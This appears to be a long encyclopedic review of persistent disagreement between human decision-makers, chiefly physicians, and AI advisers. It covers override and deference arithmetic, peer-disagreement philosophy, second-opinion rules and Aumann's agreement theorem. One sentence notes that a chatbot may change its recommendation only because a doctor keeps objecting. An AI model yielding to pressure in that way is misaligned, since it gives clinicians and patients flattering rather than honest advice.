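# Persistent disagreement between human decision-makers and AI advisers

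## What it means for a person and an AI adviser to disagree

A person and an AI adviser disagree when, for example, a physician judges a patient's CT scan to be normal but an AI system detects an abnormality in it. The physician must then decide what to do, such as send the patient home, order another test or ask a colleague. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) starts from this case and defines disagreement as any situation in which the system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can disagree with anyone in the full sense of the word, but this definition requires only that the two answers differ. Most of the research is about medicine, though judges, child-protection workers and pilots face similar problems.

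Usually the AI recommends and the person decides. Researchers call that person the human-in-the-loop, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the role by its power to override the AI's recommendations. One reason for this arrangement is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically, as *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out. The other is the hope that the person will catch the AI's mistakes.

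Germany's breast-screening programme provides an example of such disagreement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the programme at 12 sites. A radiologist first reads the mammograms without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the same images as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and the radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion. Among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the AI viewer, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists did not accept it in 1,156 of these and accepted it in the other 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

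A decision-maker who goes against an AI's recommendation *overrides* it, and one who drops their own answer and adopts the AI's *defers* to it. Either can be good or bad, depending on who was right. Rejecting correct advice is *under-reliance*, and following wrong advice is *over-reliance*.

Some researchers judge a person's reliance on an AI over a whole series of decisions, which can be misleading. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person who follows it in 7 of 10. The person seems to rely on the AI the right amount, but the final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which three recommendations the person rejected. A hospital that knows only how often its doctors override an AI therefore knows very little about whether those overrides were right.

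### Disagreement that lasts

*Initial disagreement* means that the person's answer before seeing the advice differs from the AI's. Nobody can observe it unless the person commits to that answer first. Schoeffer and colleagues separate studies that collect an answer, show the advice and then collect a final answer from studies that show the task and the advice together. In the second design, researchers can see when a doctor overrides the AI. But if the AI says "abnormal" and the doctor accepts it, they can't tell whether the doctor agreed from the start or would have said "normal" without the advice. The first design also has drawbacks, because people may anchor on the answer they have already given and many workplaces never ask for one.

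*Persistent disagreement* comes in two forms. Within a single case, it means that the two sides still differ after each has had the other's answer. The 1,156 alerts that German radiologists did not accept are examples, because the radiologists looked again, with the suspicious region marked, and kept their reading. Only the radiologists could change their answer, since image software of this type does not revise its output in response to a doctor's reasons. A chatbot can, so its answer may change too.

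Across many cases, a disagreement is persistent if it keeps recurring, even if each instance takes only a minute to settle. Suppose a radiologist repeatedly rejects an AI's alerts about one kind of scar tissue. One rejection is hard to interpret, but fifty suggest a fault in the software, a blind spot in the radiologist, or a difference in their thresholds for calling a patient back. The hospital can then find out which it is.

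A disagreement can last because the person and the AI often have different information about the same patient. Pozzi and colleagues describe an invented case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr Parker, prefers no drugs and close monitoring. She has seen that the patient is stable and has heard that the patient fears bleeding after earlier bad experiences with these drugs. The AI may have little more than the scan and the record.

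Even if the AI knew everything Dr Parker knows, the two might still disagree. Both accept that the clot is there, but they may weigh its danger against the danger of a bleed differently, and clinical guidelines do not settle which treatment is better for such a patient. Each recommendation is cautious, one about clots and the other about blood loss. Another scan would not resolve how much risk of one is worth taking to avoid the other.

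According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. Real cases mix these. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old patient whose physician thinks the symptoms suggest a stomach or bowel complaint and recommends outpatient follow-up. The AI flags a probable cardiac event and advises immediate admission. Heart tests can show whether the AI is right about the cardiac event, but whether to admit the patient in the meantime also depends on what the patient wants and what the hospital can offer.

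### Agreement can be wrong too

It is tempting to treat disagreement as the danger and agreement as the all-clear. A scheme that Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, adapted from earlier work by Jussupow and colleagues shows why that is a mistake. It sorts cases by whether the person's first answer was right and whether the AI's was:

- **True confirmation:** both are right.
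- **True conflict:** the AI is right and the person is wrong.
- **False conflict:** the AI is wrong and the person is right.
- **False confirmation:** both are wrong.

"True" and "false" describe the AI's answer, while "conflict" and "confirmation" describe how it compares with the person's. These terms describe only the starting positions, and the person can still change their mind in every case. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) stress this point in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, using data from 109 clinicians who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. In 58 of 1,508 decisions, the clinician and the AI were both right at first, but the clinician then switched to a wrong diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suspect that unrealistic explanations from the AI caused these switches. However, the clinicians judged the same lesions at least two weeks apart,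 so some of the switches may have happened because people can judge a hard image differently the second time.

False confirmation is the most awkward of the four because nothing prompts a second look. When the physician and the AI disagree, the physician at least knows that someone is wrong. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) judge false confirmation errors exceedingly difficult to detect and liken them to confirmation bias, the failure to look for evidence against what one already believes. One physician in Rosenbacke's own experiment on ear infections explained, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." But to the physician, being wrong with the AI's support feels the same as being right.

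### What disagreement could be worth

Suppose a person's first answer is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI's is right in 90. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong than on any others. Both are then right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and the other combinations can be calculated in the same way.

| Outcome | Person's first answer | AI's answer | Cases out of 100 |
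|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | right | right | 72 |
| True conflict | wrong | right | 18 |
| False conflict | right | wrong | 8 |
| False confirmation | wrong | wrong | 2 |

The person and the AI disagree in 26 cases. A person who overrides the AI in all 26 scores 72 + 8 = 80. Overriding here means keeping one's own answer when the two disagree. Someone who rejected all 100 recommendations, including those they agreed with, would score only 10. A person who always defers scores 72 + 18 = 90, the same as the AI. A person who chose the correct answer in every disagreement would score 98, because the person and the AI are both wrong in the remaining two cases.

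In this example, disagreement could raise the score from 90 to as much as 98. Researchers use the term *complementarity* when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which here means scoring above 90.

Starting from the AI's score of 90, each correct override adds a point and each mistaken one takes a point away, so overriding raises the score only if the person is right in more than half of the overrides. But the person is right in only 8 of these 26 conflicts. Tossing a coin to settle each conflict would give 85 on average, which is worse than always deferring. Even a person who kept all eight of their correct answers would have to defer in more than 10 of the 18 cases where the AI was right to score above 90, and people tend to keep their first answer whether or not it is right. To gain the full eight points, a person has to be able to tell the conflicts where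 they are right from those where the AI is, perhaps because they know something about the patient that the AI does not.

The example also shows that frequent disagreement is not a sign of a bad adviser. An AI that copied the person's judgment perfectly would never disagree, and it would be useless as a check. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI systems, where adding independent, competent advisers makes the majority more reliable and disagreement more frequent. With three such advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in about 97 cases out of 100, but all three agree in only 73.

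The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that people and AI make errors independently. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, from skin cancer to fake news, people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, with the AI right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%. But people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI even when they had not seen its answer. In the melanoma data, Wies and colleagues call the clinicians' and the AI's correctness independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without advice. This made the procedure independent, but the errors still overlapped. Clinicians were wrong on 51% of the decisions where the AI was wrong and on 30% of those where it was right, presumably because some lesions are hard for everybody. False confirmation made up 9.9% of decisions, compared with the 6.6% that independent errors would have produced.

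| How conflicts end | 100 imagined cases | 1,508 melanoma decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The person always keeps the first answer | 80% right | 66.2% right |
| The person always defers | 90% | 80.4% |
| The person picks the right side every time | 98% | 90.1% |
| What the clinicians did | – | 72.6% |

With the AI's help, the clinicians did better than they had alone but worse than if they had adopted its answer every time. They could have scored almost ten points higher than the AI by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it, but as a group they achieved none of that gain. The possible gain would have been about 13 points if their errors had been independent of the AI's, so the overlap in errors reduced it by roughly a quarter. The test used stored images, so it is weak evidence of how the same clinicians would act with a patient in the room.

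The rate of false confirmation in ordinary practice is uncertain. Rosenbacke and colleagues multiply the two error rates, as in the 100 cases, and consider a rate of 5% to 30% of joint decisions plausible in clinics. For yes-or-no questions, 30% is hard to believe if errors are independent, since a physician and an AI who both guessed would be wrong together only 25% of the time. The melanoma figure is already twice the low estimate of 5%, which is quite believable.

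All of this assumes that somebody can eventually determine which answer was right. A laboratory usually can for a melanoma, but it may never be possible for Dr Parker's patient. Dr Parker also has an option that the table leaves out. She can choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither overrides the AI nor defers to it. Rosenbacke concedes that a scheme with two answers fits poorly when the honest answer is "maybe".

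Where a right answer exists, whether anyone gains those extra points depends first on what people do when an AI adviser contradicts them, and what the adviser does when a person contradicts it. Another question is whether the disagreement improves the decision or only shows where one of them failed. When a mistake could mean that someone loses their life, liberty or children, there is also the question of who should have the last word, and who checks the cases in which nobody disagreed.

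## Philosophical arguments about who should yield

Philosophers of medicine have mainly proposed three rules for when a doctor and an AI system disagree: the doctor should defer to the system, the doctor should be free to overrule it, or a second doctor should give an opinion. Pozzi and colleagues, who sort the literature this way, think all three are too simple. Philosophical arguments can show what a rule assumes and implies, but some of them depend on how often doctors and AI systems are right, which argument alone cannot establish.

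### Disagreement between equals

The debate draws on an older one about disagreements between people. In an example that David Christensen made famous in 2007, two friends work out in their heads each diner's share of a restaurant bill. Both have seen the bill, and they have equally good records at this sort of sum. One gets $43 and the other $45. Philosophers call the friends *epistemic peers* because they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen thinks each should now be much less sure of their own figure and take the other's about as seriously.

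Adam Elga defended a general version of this idea, the *equal weight view*, in the same year. Before a disagreement, a person can estimate how likely they are to be the one who is right if a disagreement of that kind occurs. Elga's rule is that once it does occur, they should have exactly that much confidence in their answer. Someone who expected to be right in half of such disputes can't conclude that they are right this time just because their reasoning still looks good to them, since it would look good to them even if they were wrong.

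Thomas Kelly objects that this throws away the original evidence. If the bill comes to $43 each, the friend who added it up correctly has better grounds for confidence than the friend who made a mistake, and the disagreement is only one more piece of evidence. This is a plausible account of who has the better reasons, but it is less useful as advice, because the friend who made the mistake also thinks that the bill supports their figure.

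Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens brought the question into medicine in 2020. As *The Deception of Certainty* recounts, they describe peer disagreement as a dispute between two equally competent parties and ask how much weight a clinician should give to an algorithm's diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, reply that an AI system cannot be a peer. Physicians settle their differences by exchanging reasons, but a diagnostic system responds only to data, so a physician cannot resolve a disagreement by arguing with it. They think software that estimates which features of an image mattered most does not solve this, because the physician still has to turn those features into reasons.

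There are other reasons to doubt that a person and an AI adviser are peers. Christensen's tests for a peer include intelligence and freedom from bias, which Pozzi and colleagues think hardly apply to software. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, trace doctors' authority to the scientific method behind medical practice and argue that medical AI uses a different method. Unlike the friends with the bill, the person and the AI also rarely have the same evidence.

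Kempt and Nagel's argument suits the image classifiers they had in mind in 2021 better than it suits a chatbot, which can answer a doctor's objection and change its recommendation. The chatbot may change it for a good reason, or only because the doctor keeps objecting.

But a doctor can apply Elga's rule without deciding whether the AI is a peer, because the rule needs only track records. Take a yes-or-no question that the doctor gets right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor's chance of being right is

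*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

If *p* and *q* are equal, as with the two friends, this comes to one half. In the earlier example, where the person was right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, it is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%. In the melanoma data from Wies and colleagues, where the errors overlapped, the clinicians' first answers were right in about 29% of disagreements.

A doctor could fairly reply that these are averages and that the patient in front of her is not average. Elga's rule allows for this, because it depends on the chance of being right in a disagreement *like this one*. But the doctor then needs some reason, beyond feeling surer, to think that her extra information makes her right more often.

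### The case for deference

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch (2021) make the boldest case for deference, though it is conditional. They argue that practitioners have an obligation to base their verdicts on the best knowledge available. If an AI system is better than practitioners at some medical judgment, a practitioner who meets this obligation will therefore adopt the system's verdict.

Bjerring and Busch do not welcome this conclusion. In a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, they add that such a practitioner will violate "central tenets of patient-centered medicine", and they worry about paternalism. They also allow that the practical know-how doctors build up over years can excuse a practitioner who goes against a superior system, but the practitioner has to make the case for the excuse.

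Grote and Berens defend a milder view. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, each with similar confidence. Several expert clinicians' opinions probably went into training and checking the algorithm, so deferring to it "would seem like a reasonable choice". However, the dermatologist can find out very little about why the algorithm disagrees. Grote and Berens also fear that doctors will become reluctant to make their own diagnoses if a machine can challenge every one.

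The melanoma figures fit the argument for deference fairly well, but Pozzi and colleagues have several objections to that argument. They think that researchers often inflate claims about AI outperforming doctors, an objection that weakens as the systems improve. They also think that deference undervalues a doctor's trained gut feeling and what patients say about their own illness. That may be true, but it is a claim about accuracy, and experiments could show whether doctors who follow their gut feeling override the AI in the right cases.

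Their better objection is that an AI's output rarely deserves to be treated as an authority. They use Arnon Keren's (2007) definition, on which an authority's word is evidence and also a reason to stop weighing the other evidence. A doctor usually has to weigh an AI's output together with much else about the patient. Accuracy, the main reason for deferring, also applies poorly to the choice of a treatment.

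### The case for overruling

The opposite position is based on responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed *meaningful human control*, a concept from debates about autonomous weapons. The idea is that people, not computers, should ultimately control important decisions and so be morally responsible for them. On their account, a system should respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people it affects, and a person may override it when it doesn't.

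Those who defend overrides believe that doctors must be able to overrule an AI, and many laws and guidelines also require this. Pozzi and colleagues concede that hardly anyone thinks doctors should do so whenever they disagree with the AI, but they object that doctors have this power without instructions for using it. Under one international guideline, people should overrule an AI's predictions "when necessary", but the guideline doesn't specify when that is. A doctor who just dislikes computers could therefore justify an override in the same way as one who has spotted a real error.

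Pozzi and colleagues warn of the harm a mistaken override can do, citing the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England. In 2015 a person overruled its computerised safety system, and five people suffered serious injuries. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented, so the example doesn't show how common such mistakes are in hospitals.

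The arguments for deference and for overruling conflict less than they seem to. Meaningful human control is about who makes the decision, while Bjerring and Busch discuss what that person should believe. A doctor can make the final decision and still adopt the AI's answer. The argument from responsibility supports her right to decide, but she still has to work out which answer is more likely to be correct.

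### A second physician

Kempt and Nagel look at how hospitals already use second opinions. A patient may ask for one, a physician may consult a colleague, or the rules may require one, as in German breast screening. If the second physician agrees, nothing more is needed. If they disagree, the physician in charge has to justify going against an equally qualified colleague. The two can talk until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.

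An AI system could cheaply replace the physician who gives a second opinion, as long as it agrees with the first physician. When it disagrees, the physician in charge must either adopt a diagnosis she can't explain or reject one she can't rebut, and she alone answers for the result. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which another physician must give a second opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the initial one, but not if the AI confirms it with enough confidence.

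The rule works only if the physician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Kempt and Nagel recognise that some physicians will be tempted to look first, and rely on professional ethics to prevent it. They also accept that the rule gives up much of AI's speed, and would not apply it where there are no doctors, because an imperfect diagnosis is better than none. They are less clear about whether the second physician decides the case or only advises. They write of another physician resolving the conflict, but leave responsibility for the final diagnosis with the physician in charge.

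Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not let the physician simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This is a good reason to call a third doctor if there is one. But the dead colleague's note is still evidence, and it would be a mistake to ignore it because its author can no longer defend it. If no third doctor were available, the colleague's record would matter a great deal.

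Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule, which requires no check when the physician and the AI agree. Two physicians can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and they can find out which only by explaining their reasoning to each other. A physician who treats an AI's matching answer as confirmation must also justify doing so, and an opaque system makes this as hard as justifying a decision when the two disagree. If that difficulty is the reason to consult a second physician, the first physician should consult one whether or not the AI agrees. The AI would then save no work and would slow diagnosis, which Jongsma and Sand consider a strong reason to reject the rule.

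Agreement between a physician and an AI is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than Kempt and Nagel suppose. They write that without a disagreement the physician has no reason to suspect a mistake, but in the melanoma data the clinician and the AI were both wrong in about 15% of the cases where they agreed.

A hospital may still have reason to check disagreements more often than agreements. When the clinician and the AI disagreed, the clinician's first answer was wrong about 71% of the time, so a second physician would probably catch far more errors per hour by reviewing disagreements. Yet nothing else in the process would catch the 15%. A hospital could send a second physician every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, which would keep most of the time savings and give it some idea of how often the agreed answers are wrong. Researchers would need to test how well second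 physicians do at this.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreements

Three months after the rule of disagreement appeared, its two proponents and a colleague published a different approach. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, first ask what caused the conflict. They imagine a physician who uses an AI system as a second opinion on three patients with possible breast cancer:

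- **A mistake.** The physician copies down the first patient's history wrongly and plans treatment as if she had never had any. The system correctly refers to her earlier treatments.
- **A malfunction.** The system reports that the second patient has late-stage cancer. She has no complaints, and it soon emerges that the system misread her images.
- **A meaningful disagreement.** The physician finds no cancer in the third patient, while the system finds an early stage of the disease. The physician can see how the system could have reached that answer and is not certain enough to dismiss it.

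In the first two cases, whoever made the error should give way. In the third, Kempt and colleagues let the physician decide, because only a person can take responsibility. They call this the physician's "prerogative to be wrong". But they argue that the physician must have reasons, and that rejecting a reasonable AI diagnosis without any is as bad as dismissing a colleague's second opinion. They also think that a physician who consulted the system and still got the diagnosis wrong deserves less blame than one who never consulted it.

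Some writers want to protect physicians from two kinds of pressure. A physician who fears blame for contradicting a machine may stop suggesting rare diseases because those guesses are risky. Or she may let the machine answer first and then agree with it, so that no disagreement is recorded.

The scheme's weakness is that the type of conflict may not be apparent when it arises. The physician who copied the history wrongly did not know it at the time, and the AI's finding in the third patient could still be a malfunction that nobody has noticed. The scheme does provide an order for the physician to work in. She checks her own information, then the system's, and treats the conflict as a real disagreement only if she finds no error in either. A biopsy might then settle the third patient's case, since she either has cancer or does not.

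Kempt and colleagues also take a more hopeful view of conflict from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1922 that "conflict is the gadfly of thought." He meant that it stings people out of passivity and makes them observe, remember and invent. Kempt and colleagues extend this to conflicts between people and machines, which they see as opportunities to improve how a clinic works. Dewey added that conflict does not always have this effect. He claimed only that people don't reflect without it, so many conflicts could still lead to no reflection. For example, a doctor who dismisses her fortieth alert of the day may learn nothing from disagreeing with the machine.

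### The embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues test the three main positions on their invented patient, the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. Their imaginary AI system, PE-TER, performs about as well as clinicians, and the hospital has used it for more than five years. It can recommend full-dose blood thinners, a short course of them, a stronger clot-dissolving treatment, or close monitoring without drugs. Pozzi and colleagues know of no real system that yet chooses treatments for clots that doctors have already diagnosed.

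PE-TER's full dose and Dr Parker's monitoring are both defensible. Untreated lung clots can kill as many as 30% of patients, but clots as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily.

| Position | What Dr Parker does | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Gives the full dose | PE-TER may lack what she has seen and heard |
| Overruling | Monitors without drugs | She may miss a danger that PE-TER has picked up |
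| Rule of disagreement | Asks another physician | It takes time, and the colleague may propose a third treatment |
| Decide and give reasons (Kempt and colleagues) | Checks for errors, then chooses | There may be no error to find |

The case is a weaker test of deference than it looks, because Bjerring and Busch's obligation applies to an AI that is superior to the doctor, and Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that PE-TER is only comparable. If PE-TER had saved clearly more patients like this one than doctors had, Dr Parker's preference would be much harder to defend.

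They also deal with the second opinion a little too quickly. They object that clots need prompt treatment, so waiting for another physician could harm the patient. But Dr Parker's own plan is to give a stable patient no drugs and watch, and a phone call to a colleague would hardly delay that. They also worry that the colleague might suggest the clot-dissolving treatment, creating a third position. That seems unlikely, since they say themselves that doctors keep it for exceptional cases. They are right more generally, however, that a second physician may be just as uncertain as the first, and that some emergencies leave no time to call one.

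Pozzi and colleagues suggest that PE-TER compares the patient with other stable and generally healthy people, for whom the full dose worked best. This is puzzling, because the patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled before, and Pozzi and colleagues also say that PE-TER can adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding. If it has compared the patient with the wrong group, it has malfunctioned, and Dr Parker should override it without much hesitation. She would want to know whether this had happened before considering whether the disagreement was valuable.

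### Evidence, weight and values

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement that can remain when PE-TER has made no such error. The first is *evidence*, since Dr Parker and PE-TER have different information about the patient. The second is the *weight* of the evidence. Both may know about the earlier bleeding but disagree about how much it should count, which depends on how severe it was and how much the patient stands to gain from the drugs. The third is *values*. Besides surviving, a patient may want to avoid another bad experience or to understand the options.

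A doctor and an AI can recommend the same drug based on different evidence, or agree on the evidence and recommend different drugs. This is one reason a matching recommendation is weak evidence that both have understood the case.

Pozzi and colleagues say that different sources of disagreement call for different responses, but they don't match responses to sources. Some of the matches are easy to infer. If PE-TER lacks a fact, Dr Parker can enter it and run PE-TER again, or allow for the gap herself. If the two weigh the earlier bleeding differently, she needs to know what PE-TER's recommendation assumes about bleeding risk, which is an argument for systems that doctors can inspect. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue for such systems in *Critical Engagement* so that practitioners can engage critically with a recommendation. If the difference is about values, neither the doctor nor the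 software has the relevant information, and somebody should ask the patient.

However, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* points out that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and an AI when they aren't equipped to assess either. But patients can say whether they would rather run a higher risk of a bleed or of a dangerous clot, so Dr Parker can ask her patient that instead of asking whether PE-TER is reliable. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about the disagreement itself. There is a good case for doing so here, because the patient would otherwise believe that there was only one reasonable option.

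### Should every disagreement end?

Pozzi and colleagues claim that some disagreements need no resolution, whereas the rival positions all assume that one side has to prevail. A physician whom an AI contradicts has many other options, such as suspending judgment, revising her estimate of how advanced a disease is, repeating a test, looking for new evidence, changing a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. Good colleagues often go on disagreeing and use the disagreement to test their ideas. If the physician and the AI track different signs of illness, both may have detected something real.

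Real doctors seem to respond in this way, or at least say they would. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would investigate further if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. They also commonly said they would seek advice or a second opinion. *Computer Says*, by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, likewise recommends treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. Jongsma is also one of the three people who devised the embolism case, so this recommendation is not independent support.

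Dr Parker still has to do something. Monitoring without drugs and waiting for another test are treatment decisions too, and the patient cannot receive both a full dose and no dose. If "not resolving" the disagreement meant not choosing, the claim would be false.

The argument that disagreement has value is most convincing as a claim about what happens after the choice. Dr Parker can act without believing that PE-TER was wrong, and her remaining doubt can affect what she does next. If she chooses monitoring, she might repeat the scan sooner, tell the nurses which symptoms to look for and decide in advance what would make her start the drugs. If she had concluded that PE-TER was mistaken, she would have less reason to take any of these precautions. The argument applies best when a decision is reversible, and has much less force when, for example, a surgeon is deciding whether to amputate.

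Pozzi and colleagues prefer to illustrate that value with the short course of blood thinners, which they describe as a middle ground and a better-informed decision. It may be, but a compromise is not better just because it is a compromise. Treatments often can't be sensibly averaged the way two estimates of a patient's risk can. A short course exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding, which Dr Parker wanted to avoid, and may protect less well against new clots, which PE-TER's advice was meant to prevent. Like any other treatment, it needs its own evidence. The case is invented, so there is no record of how the patient did.

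### What guidance is left

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be undesirable, because the sources of disagreement are too varied and both sides may be partly right or both wrong. They say doctors should take the AI's output into account, depending on the context, the patient's condition and their own knowledge and confidence. This gives a doctor who has to make a quick decision little practical guidance. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the overruling position for leaving the doctor to work out when to do what, and their own position is open to the same criticism. Pozzi and Jongsma acknowledge part of the problem when they ask what criteria should determine which disagreements need resolving, but they do not answer the question.

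Other papers favor more structure. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* calls for a procedural framework, although it too makes the choice of method depend on the clinical context. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest that structured protocols for how physicians and algorithms interact may be promising. For trainees, *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes four steps (Surface, Explore, Evaluate and Decide) meant to turn a conflict with an AI into a chance to learn.

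These proposals are more compatible with Pozzi and colleagues than they first appear. The variety of disagreements is a good argument against a protocol that fixes *who wins*. It is a poor argument against one that fixes *what to check*, since a doctor who doesn't know the source of a disagreement needs some way to find it. The philosophers' own distinctions supply most of the steps:

1. Record the doctor's answer before showing the AI's.
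2. Check both sides for plain errors, such as a wrong history or a misread image.
3. Ask what each side knows that the other does not.
4. If a test could settle the matter in time, do it.
5. If the dispute is about which risk to accept, ask the patient.
6. If it persists, the doctor decides, writes down why, and notes what would change the decision.

Dr Parker could get through this list in well under an hour, but a doctor whose patient is about to stop breathing has no time for it, so the hospital has to choose a default for such cases in advance. Leaving the choice to context also sets a default, because the doctor on duty will then do whatever she already thought best. *Dealing With Conflicts in Medical Decisions* describes a similar outcome in disputes between parents and medical staff, where doubt about who counts as a peer usually leaves the physician with all the authority. Deferring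 to the doctor may well be the right default in an emergency. But if the AI has the better record in that kind of emergency and the doctor has no special information about the patient, Elga's rule favours the AI, and the case for following the doctor has to rest on something other than accuracy.

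## Formal models of when disagreement should end and what it is worth

With Elga's rule, a doctor can work out how confident to remain after an AI contradicts her. Economists and computer scientists have asked whether the two should still disagree once each knows the other's estimate. Their models can show which condition must have failed when a disagreement lasts, and how much anyone could gain by settling it. The models describe idealised reasoners, so they aren't evidence of what doctors actually do.

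### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event if three conditions hold:

- **A common prior.** Before seeing any evidence about the case, they would have given the same probabilities.
- **Rational updating.** Each revises those probabilities correctly, by Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in.
- **Common knowledge.** Each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

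Two people who have seen different evidence can reach agreement by sharing their estimates, without revealing the evidence itself. In Aumann's example, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. The one who got heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage on Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

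Such a summary may not show how much evidence it is based on. Three heads and a tail would also lead to an estimate of 2/3, so someone who hears "2/3" can't tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and may reasonably give their own tosses more weight. The theorem implies that the two would then keep exchanging revised estimates until their estimates matched.

Two parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract example, adapted here to medicine. A patient is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D, and is ill in A and D. The doctor can tell only whether the state is in the pair A–B or C–D. The AI can tell only whether it is D. If the true state is A, the doctor's estimate of the probability of illness is 1/2 and the AI's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But the AI can't rule out C, and in C the doctor would not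 know the AI's estimate.

The AI then announces its estimate of 1/3, which rules out D for both of them. If the state were C, the doctor would now know that the patient was well. Instead she repeats 1/2, so the AI rules out C and changes its estimate to 1/2 too. The doctor's unchanged estimate was new evidence for the AI because she gave it after hearing the AI's.

### What a lasting disagreement implies

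Suppose Dr Parker estimates her patient's risk of a serious bleed on the full dose at 10%, PE-TER estimates it at 3%, and neither estimate changes after the two are shared. Then at least one of Aumann's conditions does not hold.

Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different priors, for instance because PE-TER was trained on data from younger patients. One of them may be updating badly. Their estimates may also not be common knowledge, and they never are when the software cannot take the doctor's estimate as input. Finally, Dr Parker may doubt that PE-TER's 3% is a real estimate of risk, in which case she has little reason to treat it as a summary of evidence.

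The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Many people respect each other and still disagree, which Aumann thought might count against this view. But he did not think it settled the question, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias.

Persistent disagreement between ideal reasoners is hard to explain by uncertainty about each other's estimates or by lack of time. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate common knowledge of the estimates still rules out a large gap between them. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Scott Aaronson showed that the number of messages the reasoners need depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how complicated their evidence is. He concluded that we must therefore return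 to the question of where different priors come from.

Aumann's theorem applies to probabilities, not to choices of treatment, so a dispute about values, such as how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, can last even when all the theorem's conditions hold.

### Agreement without perfect reasoners

Doctors don't compute exact Bayesian probabilities, and a hospital can't check whether a doctor shares a prior with a piece of software. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these conditions with one about track records. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model have different information. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but she can observe things like how a patient reacts to touch. The model gives a probability and the doctor replies with hers. They take turns revising until the two probabilities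 are close enough. The outcome is then revealed to both.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. *Conversation calibration* is stricter because it also takes account of what the other side has just said. For every round and every pair of numbers *v* and *v*′, the event must happen in a share *v* of the cases in which one side answers *v* in that round right after the other has said *v*′.

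For example, suppose that in 100 cases the model opens with a 60% chance of disease and the doctor replies with 30%. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, about 30 of these patients have the disease. If the model repeated 60% for all 100, its estimate would be far too high. To stay calibrated, it has to lower its estimate or repeat 60% only for a group of patients in which about 60% have the disease.

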